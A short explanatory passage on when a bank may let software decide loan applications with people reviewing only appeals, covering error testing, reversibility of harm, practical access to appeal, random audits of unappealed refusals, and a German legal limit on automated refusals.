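If a bank lets software decide loan applications and has people review only the appeals, three conditions need to hold. First, the bank has to have tested the software's errors against the right target, because no reviewer will catch them beforehand. Second, the harm from a wrong decision has to be reversible, so a late loan may be acceptable, but three nights in jail or a week without treatment are not. Third, people have to be able to appeal in practice, which requires a clear notice, a simple form and a reviewer who can overturn the result.

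The last condition is the hardest to meet, because people who are ill, busy or unsure of the language may be the least likely to appeal, and may also be those the model knows least about. The bank could keep ten of the 45 daily reviews for randomly chosen refusals that applicants didn't appeal. If the reviewer finds as many mistakes there as among the appeals, the appeal process is missing people who need it.

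The law doesn't always allow this choice. For instance, a German bank with no lawful ground for automated refusals doesn't gain one by keeping the 90-second review. It has to either pay for the seven reviewers or lend in a way that needs fewer refusals.
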